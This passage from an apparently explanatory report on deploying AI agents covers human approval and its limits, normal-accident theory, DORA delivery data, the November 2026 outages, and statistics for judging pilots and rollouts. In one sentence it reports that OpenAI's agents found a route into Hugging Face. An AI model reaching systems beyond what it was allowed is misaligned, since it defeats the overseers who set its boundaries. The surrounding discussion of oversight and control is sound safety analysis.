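The paper recommends safeguards rather than a ban. Developers would specify what an agent may do without approval and block consequential actions until a person has checked them. Employers would give reviewers breaks, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from the output from approving it. The paper also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, although physicians who did something similar in the heart-sound experiment ended up less accurate.

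Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The difference is real, but it does not prove that people will fail to adapt. If overseers do get worse as agents get better, approval will be least reliable for the most capable agents, and a company will have to limit what those agents can do.

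Two of the three researchers behind that paper had already argued for a firmer limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The earlier paper sets out five levels of autonomy, from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code. It argues that risks to people grow as people give up control, and finds no clear benefit at the highest level to set against many foreseeable harms. It cites a night in 1980 when US computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

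The 2025 analysis is based on a review of research and product claims, and does not measure harm at each level of autonomy. It also defines full autonomy in two ways. The table of levels includes any model that creates and runs new code, which would cover an ordinary coding agent in a sealed test environment. The main text defines it more narrowly, as systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The narrower definition is easier to defend, but it requires a developer to know that the constraints will hold.

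### What a company would withhold

Perrow thought that society should abandon, sharply scale back or completely redesign complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. Few companies run agents that could cause such an accident, but milder versions of his remedies suit ordinary uses.

The shop with the 3,000 mistaken orders could begin with narrow permissions. The purchasing agent could draft orders but not send them, and the archiving agent could mark old records but not move them. The shop could also separate its systems by giving each agent its own copy of the data and merging the changes once a day at a single checkpoint. Air traffic controllers do something similar. As Dulac and colleagues explain, they divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct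 a mistake.

A built-in delay can prevent much of the harm from a faulty agent without any improvement in the agent or its reviewers. The faulty refund agent described earlier paid 610 wrong refunds in the 25.4 hours that an overloaded reviewer took to stop it. If the shop had held every refund for 24 hours, it would have paid only about 34 of them by then and could have cancelled the rest. However, every honest customer would have waited an extra day. Sagan, in *On the Brink*, applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, arguing that no policy goal requires the United States to keep more than a thousand of them on a hair trigger.

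Manual fallback is the most expensive of these remedies to maintain. A shop that wants people to take over when it halts its AI agents has to employ enough staff to do the work, and have them process some refunds by hand every week so that they remember how.

The last remedy is to leave the agent out. For years the US Air Force kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air so that an attack could not destroy them all on the ground. It ended the practice the day after one of them crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 and contaminated the area. The United States kept its nuclear deterrent and gave up one especially dangerous way of operating it. A company can likewise ask which part of an agent's benefit depends on its riskiest permission. If an agent finds the cause of a software failure in two minutes, the company loses little of the benefit by having an engineer spend ten minutes checking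 and applying the repair.

### The dispute over normal accidents

Scholars of high-reliability organisations answer Perrow by pointing to hazardous systems that have run well for decades, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's summary of their position, which is that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". The carrier crews that Rochlin and colleagues studied handled Perrow's dilemma about authority by following rank in quiet periods and expertise in busy ones.

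Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. A carrier in peacetime can delay or cancel flights, and its crew understands the technology almost completely. If so, the good safety records do not contradict Perrow. But the reply shows a weakness in his theory. Perrow listed the traits of each kind of system but gave no scale for measuring them, so experts can disagree about where the same flight deck belongs on the grid, and a defender of the theory can call any safe system loosely coupled after the fact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment has to describe the interactions that matter in it.

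Many famous accidents also fit the theory badly. Perrow wrote that *Challenger*, the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. He thought preventable failures of single components were far more common. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further and call it a misconception that such disasters come from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. That is a stronger argument for better controls than for withholding authority from AI systems.

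Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic about engineering, because he considered only redundancy as a safety measure. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling, and they can prepare for an accident without predicting its cause, as when a ship carries lifeboats. Perrow recommended redesign too, so the two sides disagree more about whether an accident is inevitable without it than about what to do.

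Whether accidents are inevitable hardly matters for a refund agent, since a shop can survive a normal accident that costs a few thousand dollars. The success of aircraft carriers gives little reason to expect that companies can run agents safely, because a company's agents change much faster than a carrier's equipment. Perrow's two dimensions are useful mainly as design advice. A company decides how many agents share a database and how quickly their changes take effect, and it can alter both far more cheaply than a power company can rebuild a reactor.

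Two systems that look separate on a company's diagram may be tightly coupled in practice if a capable agent finds a route between them, as happened when OpenAI's agents found a route into Hugging Face. The company therefore has good reason to remove any connection such agents do not need, even if it looks harmless on its own.

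## Does faster software delivery cause more failures?

The three views predict different results when an organisation speeds up. Supporters of early deployment expect a team that often releases small changes to have no more failures per change than a slow team, and to recover from them sooner. People who want controls to set the pace expect speed to do little harm until there are more changes than people and tests can check, and then expect failures to rise. People who would withhold authority from AI systems care less about the average failure rate. They expect frequent changes to a complex, tightly coupled system to create more unforeseen interactions, a few of which will cause serious accidents even at a company with a good record.

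Software offers the best test of these predictions, because companies log every change to their code and usually notice when a service fails.

### How DORA measures speed and failure

DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It used four measures for years and added a fifth, rework rate, in 2024. The definitions below follow *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey).

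| Measure | What it means | What DORA counts it as |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often a team releases changes | Speed |
| Lead time | Time from a developer saving a finished change to the change running in the live service | Speed |
| Recovery time | Time to recover from a release that failed | Speed |
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair | Instability |
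| Rework rate | Share of releases that nobody planned and that respond to an incident | Instability |

A team that takes longer to repair its failures therefore scores as slower, not as less stable.

DORA's best-known finding is that speed and stability go together. Google's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) sorts survey respondents into seven groups. Nearly 40% belong to two groups that combine above-average speed with low instability, and Google concludes that the trade-off between the two "is a myth". Another 15% have stable systems but work slowly, so caution can also work.

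A correlation across teams does not show what happens when one team speeds up. Suppose one team has excellent automated tests and another has weak ones, and both double their pace without improving their tests.

| | Strong tests, before | Strong tests, after | Weak tests, before | Weak tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a month | 100 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Change failure rate | 4% | 6% | 20% | 30% |
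| Failures a month | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Time to recover from each | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Hours of disruption a month | 2 | 6 | 24 | 72 |

In a survey taken before or after the change, the faster team would have the lower failure rate and the shorter disruption. Yet speeding up tripled the failures at both teams. DORA's finding is good evidence that a company can be both fast and reliable, but weak evidence that it can speed up without having more failures.

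### Approval boards

Many companies try to prevent failures by requiring approval for changes from a board or a senior manager outside the team. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that the programme's 2019 survey linked this practice to slower delivery and found no evidence that it reduced failures. *Accelerate* had earlier reported the same. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA counts slow delivery as part of low performance, so some of that difference reflects the time boards take rather than more failures.

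Failures may also lead organisations to set up approval boards. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after problems with stability. If boards are more common where the work is riskier, a failure rate no worse than that of organisations without boards could mean that boards help. DORA believes instead that boards make failures more likely by causing larger releases, and it says its data support this.

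DORA recommends that another developer check each change before release as part of the team's normal work, that automated tests catch common faults, and that people give risky changes extra attention. This advice assumes that colleagues have time to review. It dates from when people wrote nearly all the code, and AI has since put the most pressure on this kind of review. The finding is a good reason to move checks closer to the people who understand the work, but not to do fewer of them.

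### What DORA found about AI

DORA's 2024 survey linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to a 7.2% fall in stability and a 1.5% fall in speed, according to TechTarget. Those estimates are out of date because coding agents became widely available only in early 2025. RedMonk (2025) reports that the link with speed had turned positive by the 2025 survey, but teams that used more AI still reported more instability. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, described higher throughput, "but often at the cost of stability".

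Harvey told TechTarget that he was not surprised that speed improved before stability, because companies always feel pressure to move faster. His explanation implies that the instability will fade as teams gain experience. A later annual survey could test that, but the 2025 edition appears to be the latest. In June 2026 DORA published findings on the financial return from AI, which @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026) summarises. DORA warns of an early dip in productivity while people learn the tools, spend longer checking AI's code, and find that testing and approval have become bottlenecks. It calls the dip normal and advises companies to budget for it.

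All these results are correlations between survey answers. Respondents estimate their own team's failure rate by choosing a range, and the most common choice in 2025 was 8% to 16%. A team whose failure rate rose from 9% to 15% would not change its answer. A manager under pressure may also buy AI tools and cut testing in the same month, which would link AI with instability even if the tools did no harm. Still, the link with instability appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 surveys, even though the result for speed reversed, which makes it harder to dismiss as chance.

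### One company that doubled its output

He and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a company's own records instead of people's estimates. Their study, cited earlier on reviewers' workload, covers 802 developers at the company whose technology chief wanted to double merged pull requests per engineer. The main analysis uses the 564 active for at least three months, of whom 451 started using AI and 113 never did.

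He and colleagues measured how each developer's monthly output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This difference-in-differences design removes the effects of lasting differences between developers, such as talent, and of anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as a holiday.

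The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would probably have happened without AI. The preferred estimate from He and colleagues is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and estimates of the average effect over the whole period range from about 14% to 42% depending on the method.

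Quality measures changed much less. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The share that developers merged into the code gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as roughly stable. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

However, at the April 2026 level of AI use, the number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The argument that small changes are safer does not apply to a company whose changes are becoming both more frequent and larger.

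### What a flat revert rate can show

Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. The revert rate can therefore stay flat while quality declines, if people also become worse at noticing faults.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 40 (4%) | 120 (6%) |
| Faults that someone notices | 30 | 60 |
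| Faults that developers revert | 10 | 20 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |
| Faults that nobody notices | 10 | 60 |

The revert rate stays the same, although the share of faulty changes rises by half and six times as many faults go unnoticed. Overloaded reviewers could cause both problems, because they let more faults through and know less about the code when something goes wrong later.

At He and colleagues' company, the revert rate stayed flat as human review fell. This counts against the fear that less human review would let through many more changes that break the service at once. AI review tools or automated tests may have caught such changes, or human reviewers may never have caught many. The revert rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a seeded-error test could.

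It is also unclear how far other companies have reduced human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before coding agents existed. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. The review rate fell most for people the study calls fleet operators, whose output shows strong signs of automation. It dropped from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% among projects that stayed active throughout.

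Two studies of pull requests give mixed evidence on how closely people review AI's work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments than changes by people, and that changes from all five merged faster on average. More comments may mean closer attention or more confusing code. Neither study shows how many faults the reviewers missed.

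### Much more code, a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using the previous year made it less likely that the comparison group was using the same tools undetected.

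The table shows the cumulative increase as developers add each kind of tool. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a finished version that people can install or use.

| Tools in use | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types | 40% | 10% |
| Autocomplete and agents that work alongside a person | 140% | 30% |
| Both of these and agents that work alone | 180% | No estimate |

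The fairer comparison in the study is between 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a very large gap. Summaries often use 180% more commits instead, but Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 means not easily. If the two mattered equally, the model would make output

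(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of AI-written code and H is the human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the shape of the result explains why a company can produce far more code and release little more software.

This bottleneck limits how many new versions reach users, so there are fewer chances for a release to fail. But if commits rise by 140% and releases by 30%, the average release contains roughly 85% more commits, and by DORA's own reasoning, larger releases are riskier. A manager who sees only a modest rise in deployment frequency could miss that each deployment has become much harder to check.

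Demirer and colleagues could not determine whether those releases failed more often, because they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data exclude most software that companies build for internal use. They found more new apps in major app stores, but no increase in total use.

The increase in speed is also uneven. CircleCI (2026), which sells tools for testing and releasing software, analysed nearly 28 million automated runs from September 2025. Average daily runs had grown 59% in a year, but the median team's had grown only 4%. Most teams had therefore barely sped up, so an industry-wide failure rate would be a poor guide to failures at the few that had. Spotify, one of the faster companies, more than doubled its monthly merged changes and then reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to roll changes back, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than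 Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a week, and many people blamed AI. In *'A failure of implementation'*, published in *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) described how AI can indirectly cause outages. AI models find security flaws quickly, and technical staff rush to patch them before attackers use similar models to exploit them. Some of these hurried patches break something else.

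The evidence for this varies by outage. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) collects what most of the organisations had disclosed.

| Organisation | What failed | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Exchange Online email, for nearly a day from 12 November | Two software bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months | Microsoft |
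| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aircraft communications and radar data on 13 November, with more than 12,000 flights cancelled | A problem with a router in Arkansas | The FAA |
| United Airlines | Apps for pilots, for 30 minutes | A technical problem | United |
| Apple | Some of its systems | A technical problem | Apple |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information, on 17 November | Not a cyberattack | Officials |
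| NSA | The same network | A badly implemented patch | A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner |
| Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase | Banking services | Badly implemented patches | The same spokesperson |

The evidence linking AI to failures is strongest for the NSA and the banks, though it is second-hand. Forlini cites a *Washington Sun* report that the banks' chief executives and the NSA told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. If that report is accurate, the affected organisations have confirmed the cause themselves, but a public account of which patch failed and why would be much better evidence.

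The link is weaker for Microsoft. According to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, the company said that neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent caused its outage. It blamed a hidden software fault that surfaced when network traffic changed and some of the equipment that handles it was out of action. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, offered a broader explanation for the week's disruptions, saying that companies are patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. That could explain some outages, but it does not match what Microsoft and the FAA described.

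Several executives and security specialists told Forlini that staff lack time to test every patch, or that a person who approves one may not see which other systems it affects. Their account is plausible and matches the research on overloaded reviewers, but it is not evidence of what happened at any particular bank. Some of the executives also sell related technology.

Even if patches caused the bank outages, the failure rate is unknown because nobody has published how many patches the banks applied successfully. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. If a bank applies ten times as many patches and the same small share of them fail, customers will suffer from ten times as many failures, even though nobody has become less careful.

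These outages complicate the case for slowing down. Under an error budget, a team stops releasing changes after too many failures, but a bank that stops patching leaves open flaws that attackers may already know about. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the situation to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The bank can still delay new features and have its reviewers work on security fixes instead. It should also make sure it can roll back a patch, because it may have to release one before testing it fully.

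The Microsoft outage also shows how recovery time can understate harm. Microsoft restored its service after about a day, but the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment counters closed over the weekend while staff checked them. The council had them all running again by Monday afternoon, 16 November. Microsoft's recovery time would not include that extra delay.

### An experiment that would settle more

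A company could test the effect of speed directly by randomly limiting how fast some of its services may change. Firms have already run similar experiments for *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, giving an AI coding assistant to a random subset of 4,867 developers. The developers with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks than the others. That result is about output, not failures, but it shows that firms are willing to randomise how their programmers work.

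To test whether faster delivery causes more failures, a company would need four groups of services. Two groups would keep their current rate of change, and two would double it. Within each pair, one group would get extra reviewers and better tests. The company would count failures per change and per month, record how long each failure lasted and how much harm it did, and deliberately insert errors to see whether reviewers and tests catch them. It would also track the size of each change, since teams held to their current rate may combine several changes into one.

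If early deployment is as safe as its supporters think, the failure rate per change should stay about the same in the faster groups, as long as the changes remain small. If safety depends on controls, failures should rise mainly in the fast group without extra reviewers and tests.

The number of services the company needs depends on how rare the failures are. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

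7.84 × (a + b) ÷ (b − a)²

services for a year, where a and b are the average yearly failures per service at the slower and the faster pace. If doubling the pace raises ordinary failures from six a year to nine, 13 services per group would be enough. The formula assumes that failures are independent and the services otherwise alike, so a real trial would need several times that number.

Severe failures are much harder to study. If each service has one every ten years on average, and the faster pace makes them 50% more common, the company would need about 784 services in each group to detect the increase. Few companies could run that trial alone, but several could pool their results if they agreed on what counts as a severe failure and reported every one. However, a failure at a shared supplier or network could take down hundreds of services together, leaving the trial with far fewer independent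 failures than expected for its size. Such widespread failures are also the accidents that most worry people who would withhold authority from AI systems.

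## What a successful pilot shows about a larger rollout

Severe failures are so rare that the experiment described above would need hundreds of services to study them. A pilot, in which a company tries an AI system on a small scale, has the same problem. If the insurer tests an agent on 1,000 claims and finds no mistakes, people who favour early deployment will want to give it many more claims. People who want to expand only as fast as controls allow will reply that a serious failure could easily be too rare to turn up in 1,000 claims. Both can be right, because a pilot may rule out common failures and still provide very little evidence about rare ones.

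### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p, and the result of one task has no effect on the next. The chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is then the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tasks without a failure.

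| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The agent may fail less often than the bound allows, or never. A clean pilot is strong evidence against common failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 1,000 clean tasks in a row would be about one in 23,000.

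Whether a bound of 0.3% is good enough depends on what each failure costs. If the online shop pays a million $50 refunds and 3,000 of them are mistakes, it loses $150,000 out of $50 million, which it may be willing to accept. If each of those 3,000 failures is a $50,000 payment to a fraudster, the loss is $150 million. The same pilot could justify expansion in the first case but not in the second.

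A task counts as clean only if someone has checked it. The insurer's 500 agents could complete 300,000 tasks in 15 days, but its four reviewers, at 100 checks a day each, would need 750 working days to check them. If the reviewers catch only 80% of failures, the bound on the failure rate rises to 3.75/n, and they would have to check 375,000 tasks to establish a rate below 1 in 100,000. A company's governance capacity therefore limits both how many agents it can oversee and how fast it can gather evidence.

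### Why a real rollout can be worse than the bound

The rule of three treats the pilot as a random sample of everything the agent will do later, but real pilots rarely are, partly because their tasks often resemble each other. Suppose the 1,000 claims arrive on only 20 kinds of form, and the agent either reads a given kind correctly every time or misreads it every time. The pilot then amounts to 20 independent tests, and the insurer can only rule out the agent misreading more than about 14% of the kinds of form in use.

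Later users may also bring different cases than the first ones did. If a company starts with simple claims, which make up 90% of the total, it learns nothing about how the agent handles the other 10%. An agent that never fails on simple claims but fails on 5% of the rest would make 5,000 mistakes in a million claims, well above the upper limit of 3,000 estimated with the rule of three.

A larger rollout also creates new combinations of agents. A pilot with five agents tests only ten of the 124,750 pairs that 500 agents can form. This is the main reason people who would withhold some authority from AI systems are unimpressed by pilots that run without problems.

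Finally, pilots tend to get more attention than ordinary work. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 2% of claims and reviewers catch 95% of those mistakes during the pilot, so one gets through per 1,000 claims. If busier reviewers later catch only 40%, 12 get through per 1,000 claims, even though the agent has not changed.

### How far a clean record reaches

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents, in software that controls aircraft, trains and nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone can conclude from a long test without failures. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For someone who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance of a further period t without failure, after a clean period t₀, is

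t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Civil aircraft systems must often have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To be even 50% confident from test results alone that a system would run for a billion hours without failing, engineers would first have to run it that long without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

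As testing continues, fixing the faults it finds improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose faults engineers repaired as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the ones that remain cause failures increasingly rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. With 5,000 copies in use, each of those faults would cause an error about once a year across all the copies.

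A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident that it hadn't except another long run without failures. This complicates the argument that companies should deploy early and learn from use, because each time a company changes a model, prompt or permission in response to what it learned, the evidence it has already collected becomes weaker.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much safety evidence from one setting might still count when a self-driving vehicle moves to another. In its example, engineers start 80% confident in a safety claim, and 200 clean trials in the new setting raise this to 84%. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raises it to about 90%, but further old trials add very little. The example also assumes good reason to think that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old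 one. A company may lack such a reason when a supplier replaces the model behind its agents.

### Using past success to choose the next step

Companies usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed, lets them use that knowledge without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative version needs much less information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an engineer who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the most pessimistic one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*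 (2025) explains that the result can be the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m tasks correctly, given its record so far.

In a simple case, a company believes with probability θ that its agent cannot cause a certain failure at all. If it can, the failure rate is some unknown q. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m will also be clean is at least the smallest value, over all possible q, of

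[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The table compares this minimum with Littlewood and Strigini's result for someone who starts with no useful knowledge.

| Size of the next step | No useful knowledge | 50% confident at the start | 90% confident at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean tasks so far | 91% | 97% | 99.6% |
| The same number | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| Ten times as many | 9% | 60% | 93% |
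| A thousand times as many | 0.1% | 50% | 90% |

The last row describes a company that goes straight from 1,000 tasks to a million. Its guaranteed chance of avoiding the failure is no higher than its confidence before the pilot, so the pilot has added almost nothing. The same pilot adds much more if the next step is small.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini applied this idea to self-driving vehicles under the name "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that they consider the practice inevitable, because nobody can be certain that a vehicle is safe before it goes into use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their method as tying each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. The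 risk stays small at first, and safe operation then supports larger steps.

An insurer could adapt the method to one serious failure, such as paying the wrong person:

1. Before the pilot, staff write down how confident they are that the agent cannot cause this failure, and why.
2. They run the agent on a random sample of the claims it will eventually handle, including the difficult ones, with the level of review they expect to have later.
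3. A separate check looks for the failure in every case. For wrong payments, software could compare each bank account with the customer's verified details.
4. The insurer makes each new step small enough to keep the minimum chance of no failure at 95%.
5. If the failure occurs, the insurer stops expanding. It restarts the count after any important change to the agent.

If the insurer starts with 50% confidence, each step can be about a fifth as large as all the clean work so far, and going from 1,000 claims to a million takes 38 steps. If it starts with 90% confidence, each step can be three times as large as the clean work so far, and the same expansion takes five steps.

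Good evidence before the pilot can therefore make expansion much faster. Few people could reasonably be 90% confident that a broad-purpose agent will never make a serious mistake. That confidence is more reasonable for one particular failure if a reliable control outside the agent prevents it. For example, an insurer can be much surer that an agent will never pay more than $10,000 if the payment system rejects larger payments than if the agent is only told not to make them. This supports the view that controls should set the pace of expansion, but it also shows that good controls can justify expanding quickly.

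The 95% applies to each step separately. With 50% confidence at the start, the chance of completing all 38 steps without a failure may be only about 50%. Small steps give the insurer a chance to stop before the failure has happened many times, but they cannot make an unsafe agent safe. If even one failure would be intolerable, a slower rollout is not enough, and the insurer needs a way to prevent the failure.

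The procedure is too strict when mistakes are minor and reversible. A company could then make each step as large as all the work it has already completed without a failure. Even if the failure rate were at the upper bound given by the rule of three, the next step would produce about three failures on average. Each step would double the total, so ten steps would take the company from 1,000 tasks to about a million.

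### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

A company that relies on human review needs to know how well the agent and its reviewers work together. READY, the method that Chatrath and colleagues tested on clinical audits in September 2026, is designed to measure this. When an agent's stated confidence fell below a chosen level, the case went to a clinician, so overall reliability was

(share accepted without review × accuracy on those cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

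For Sonnet 5, this was roughly 70.4% × 84% + 29.6% × 90%, or 86%.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's confidence level using 375 audits, then tested it unchanged on 375 others. They used separate audits because a rule chosen to fit one set of cases usually does worse on new ones. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the statistical estimate, not just the average, reached the 76% target.

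Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified. The exception was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which scored 76.2% but had a lower bound of only 72.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only because its rule sent every case to a clinician, which saves no review. The researchers had also aimed five points above the target when they chose each rule. Across a range of targets, 95% of the rules qualified with this margin and only 46% without it. A company that expands when its pilot barely reaches the target should therefore expect to miss it often in the larger rollout.

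The weakest part of the study is the reviewing clinicians' success rate, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed was 90% rather than measuring it. They calculated how low it could fall before each system no longer qualified. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if clinicians resolved 68% of their cases correctly, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna would need 89%. If overloaded clinicians became slightly less accurate, Luna could therefore be disqualified without any change in the model.

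READY also cannot establish that severe failures are very rare. Even if all 375 test cases had gone perfectly, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.8% on the failure rate. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. The result applies only to the kind of work tested, and Chatrath and colleagues say a material change to the agent, its tools or its cases calls for a new test. They leave open how a company should detect such changes while the agent is in use.

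### Whether harms appear without use

All these methods assume that a company learns about an agent by using it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines what happens if people can also learn by waiting. It models a whole economy in which a new technology raises output but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so in this model it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

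In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a future one has fallen to about 8%. If half the industries that adopt the technology could not give it up, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the technology improves faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology would also do more damage. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption only when the possible damage is large, and the timings depend on inputs that nobody knows well.

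The conclusion also depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate however many industries use the technology. They argued that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but acknowledged that early use might help society learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed that faster adoption can be better if harms appear only through use, because waiting then delays the benefits without revealing the harms.

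An invented example shows how the answer changes. A company can adopt an agent fully now or wait a year. The agent will bring in $1 million a year if it is harmless, but there is a 30% chance that it has a hidden fault that will lose the company $3 million a year. A year of full use would reveal any fault. The company values next year's money at 90% of this year's. The table gives the expected result over two years, in millions of dollars.

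| | Only use reveals the fault | A year of outside research also reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The company can withdraw the agent | Adopt now: +0.43; wait: 0 | Adopt now: +0.43; wait: +0.63 |
| The company cannot withdraw it | Adopt now: −0.38; wait: 0 | Adopt now: −0.38; wait: +0.63 |

Adopting now is better only in the top left cell. The company expects to lose $200,000 in the first year, but it learns whether to continue, and that knowledge is worth more than the loss. The company should wait if research would reveal the fault anyway. It should also wait if it could not withdraw the agent, because it would discover the fault too late to act on it.

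The choice between speed and caution therefore depends mainly on whether people must use the technology to discover its harms. The case for speed also requires adoption to be reversible. The need for real use varies by type of failure. Security researchers can look for ways to trick an agent before any customer uses it, but they would find it much harder to predict how thousands of job applicants will change their applications once an agent screens them.

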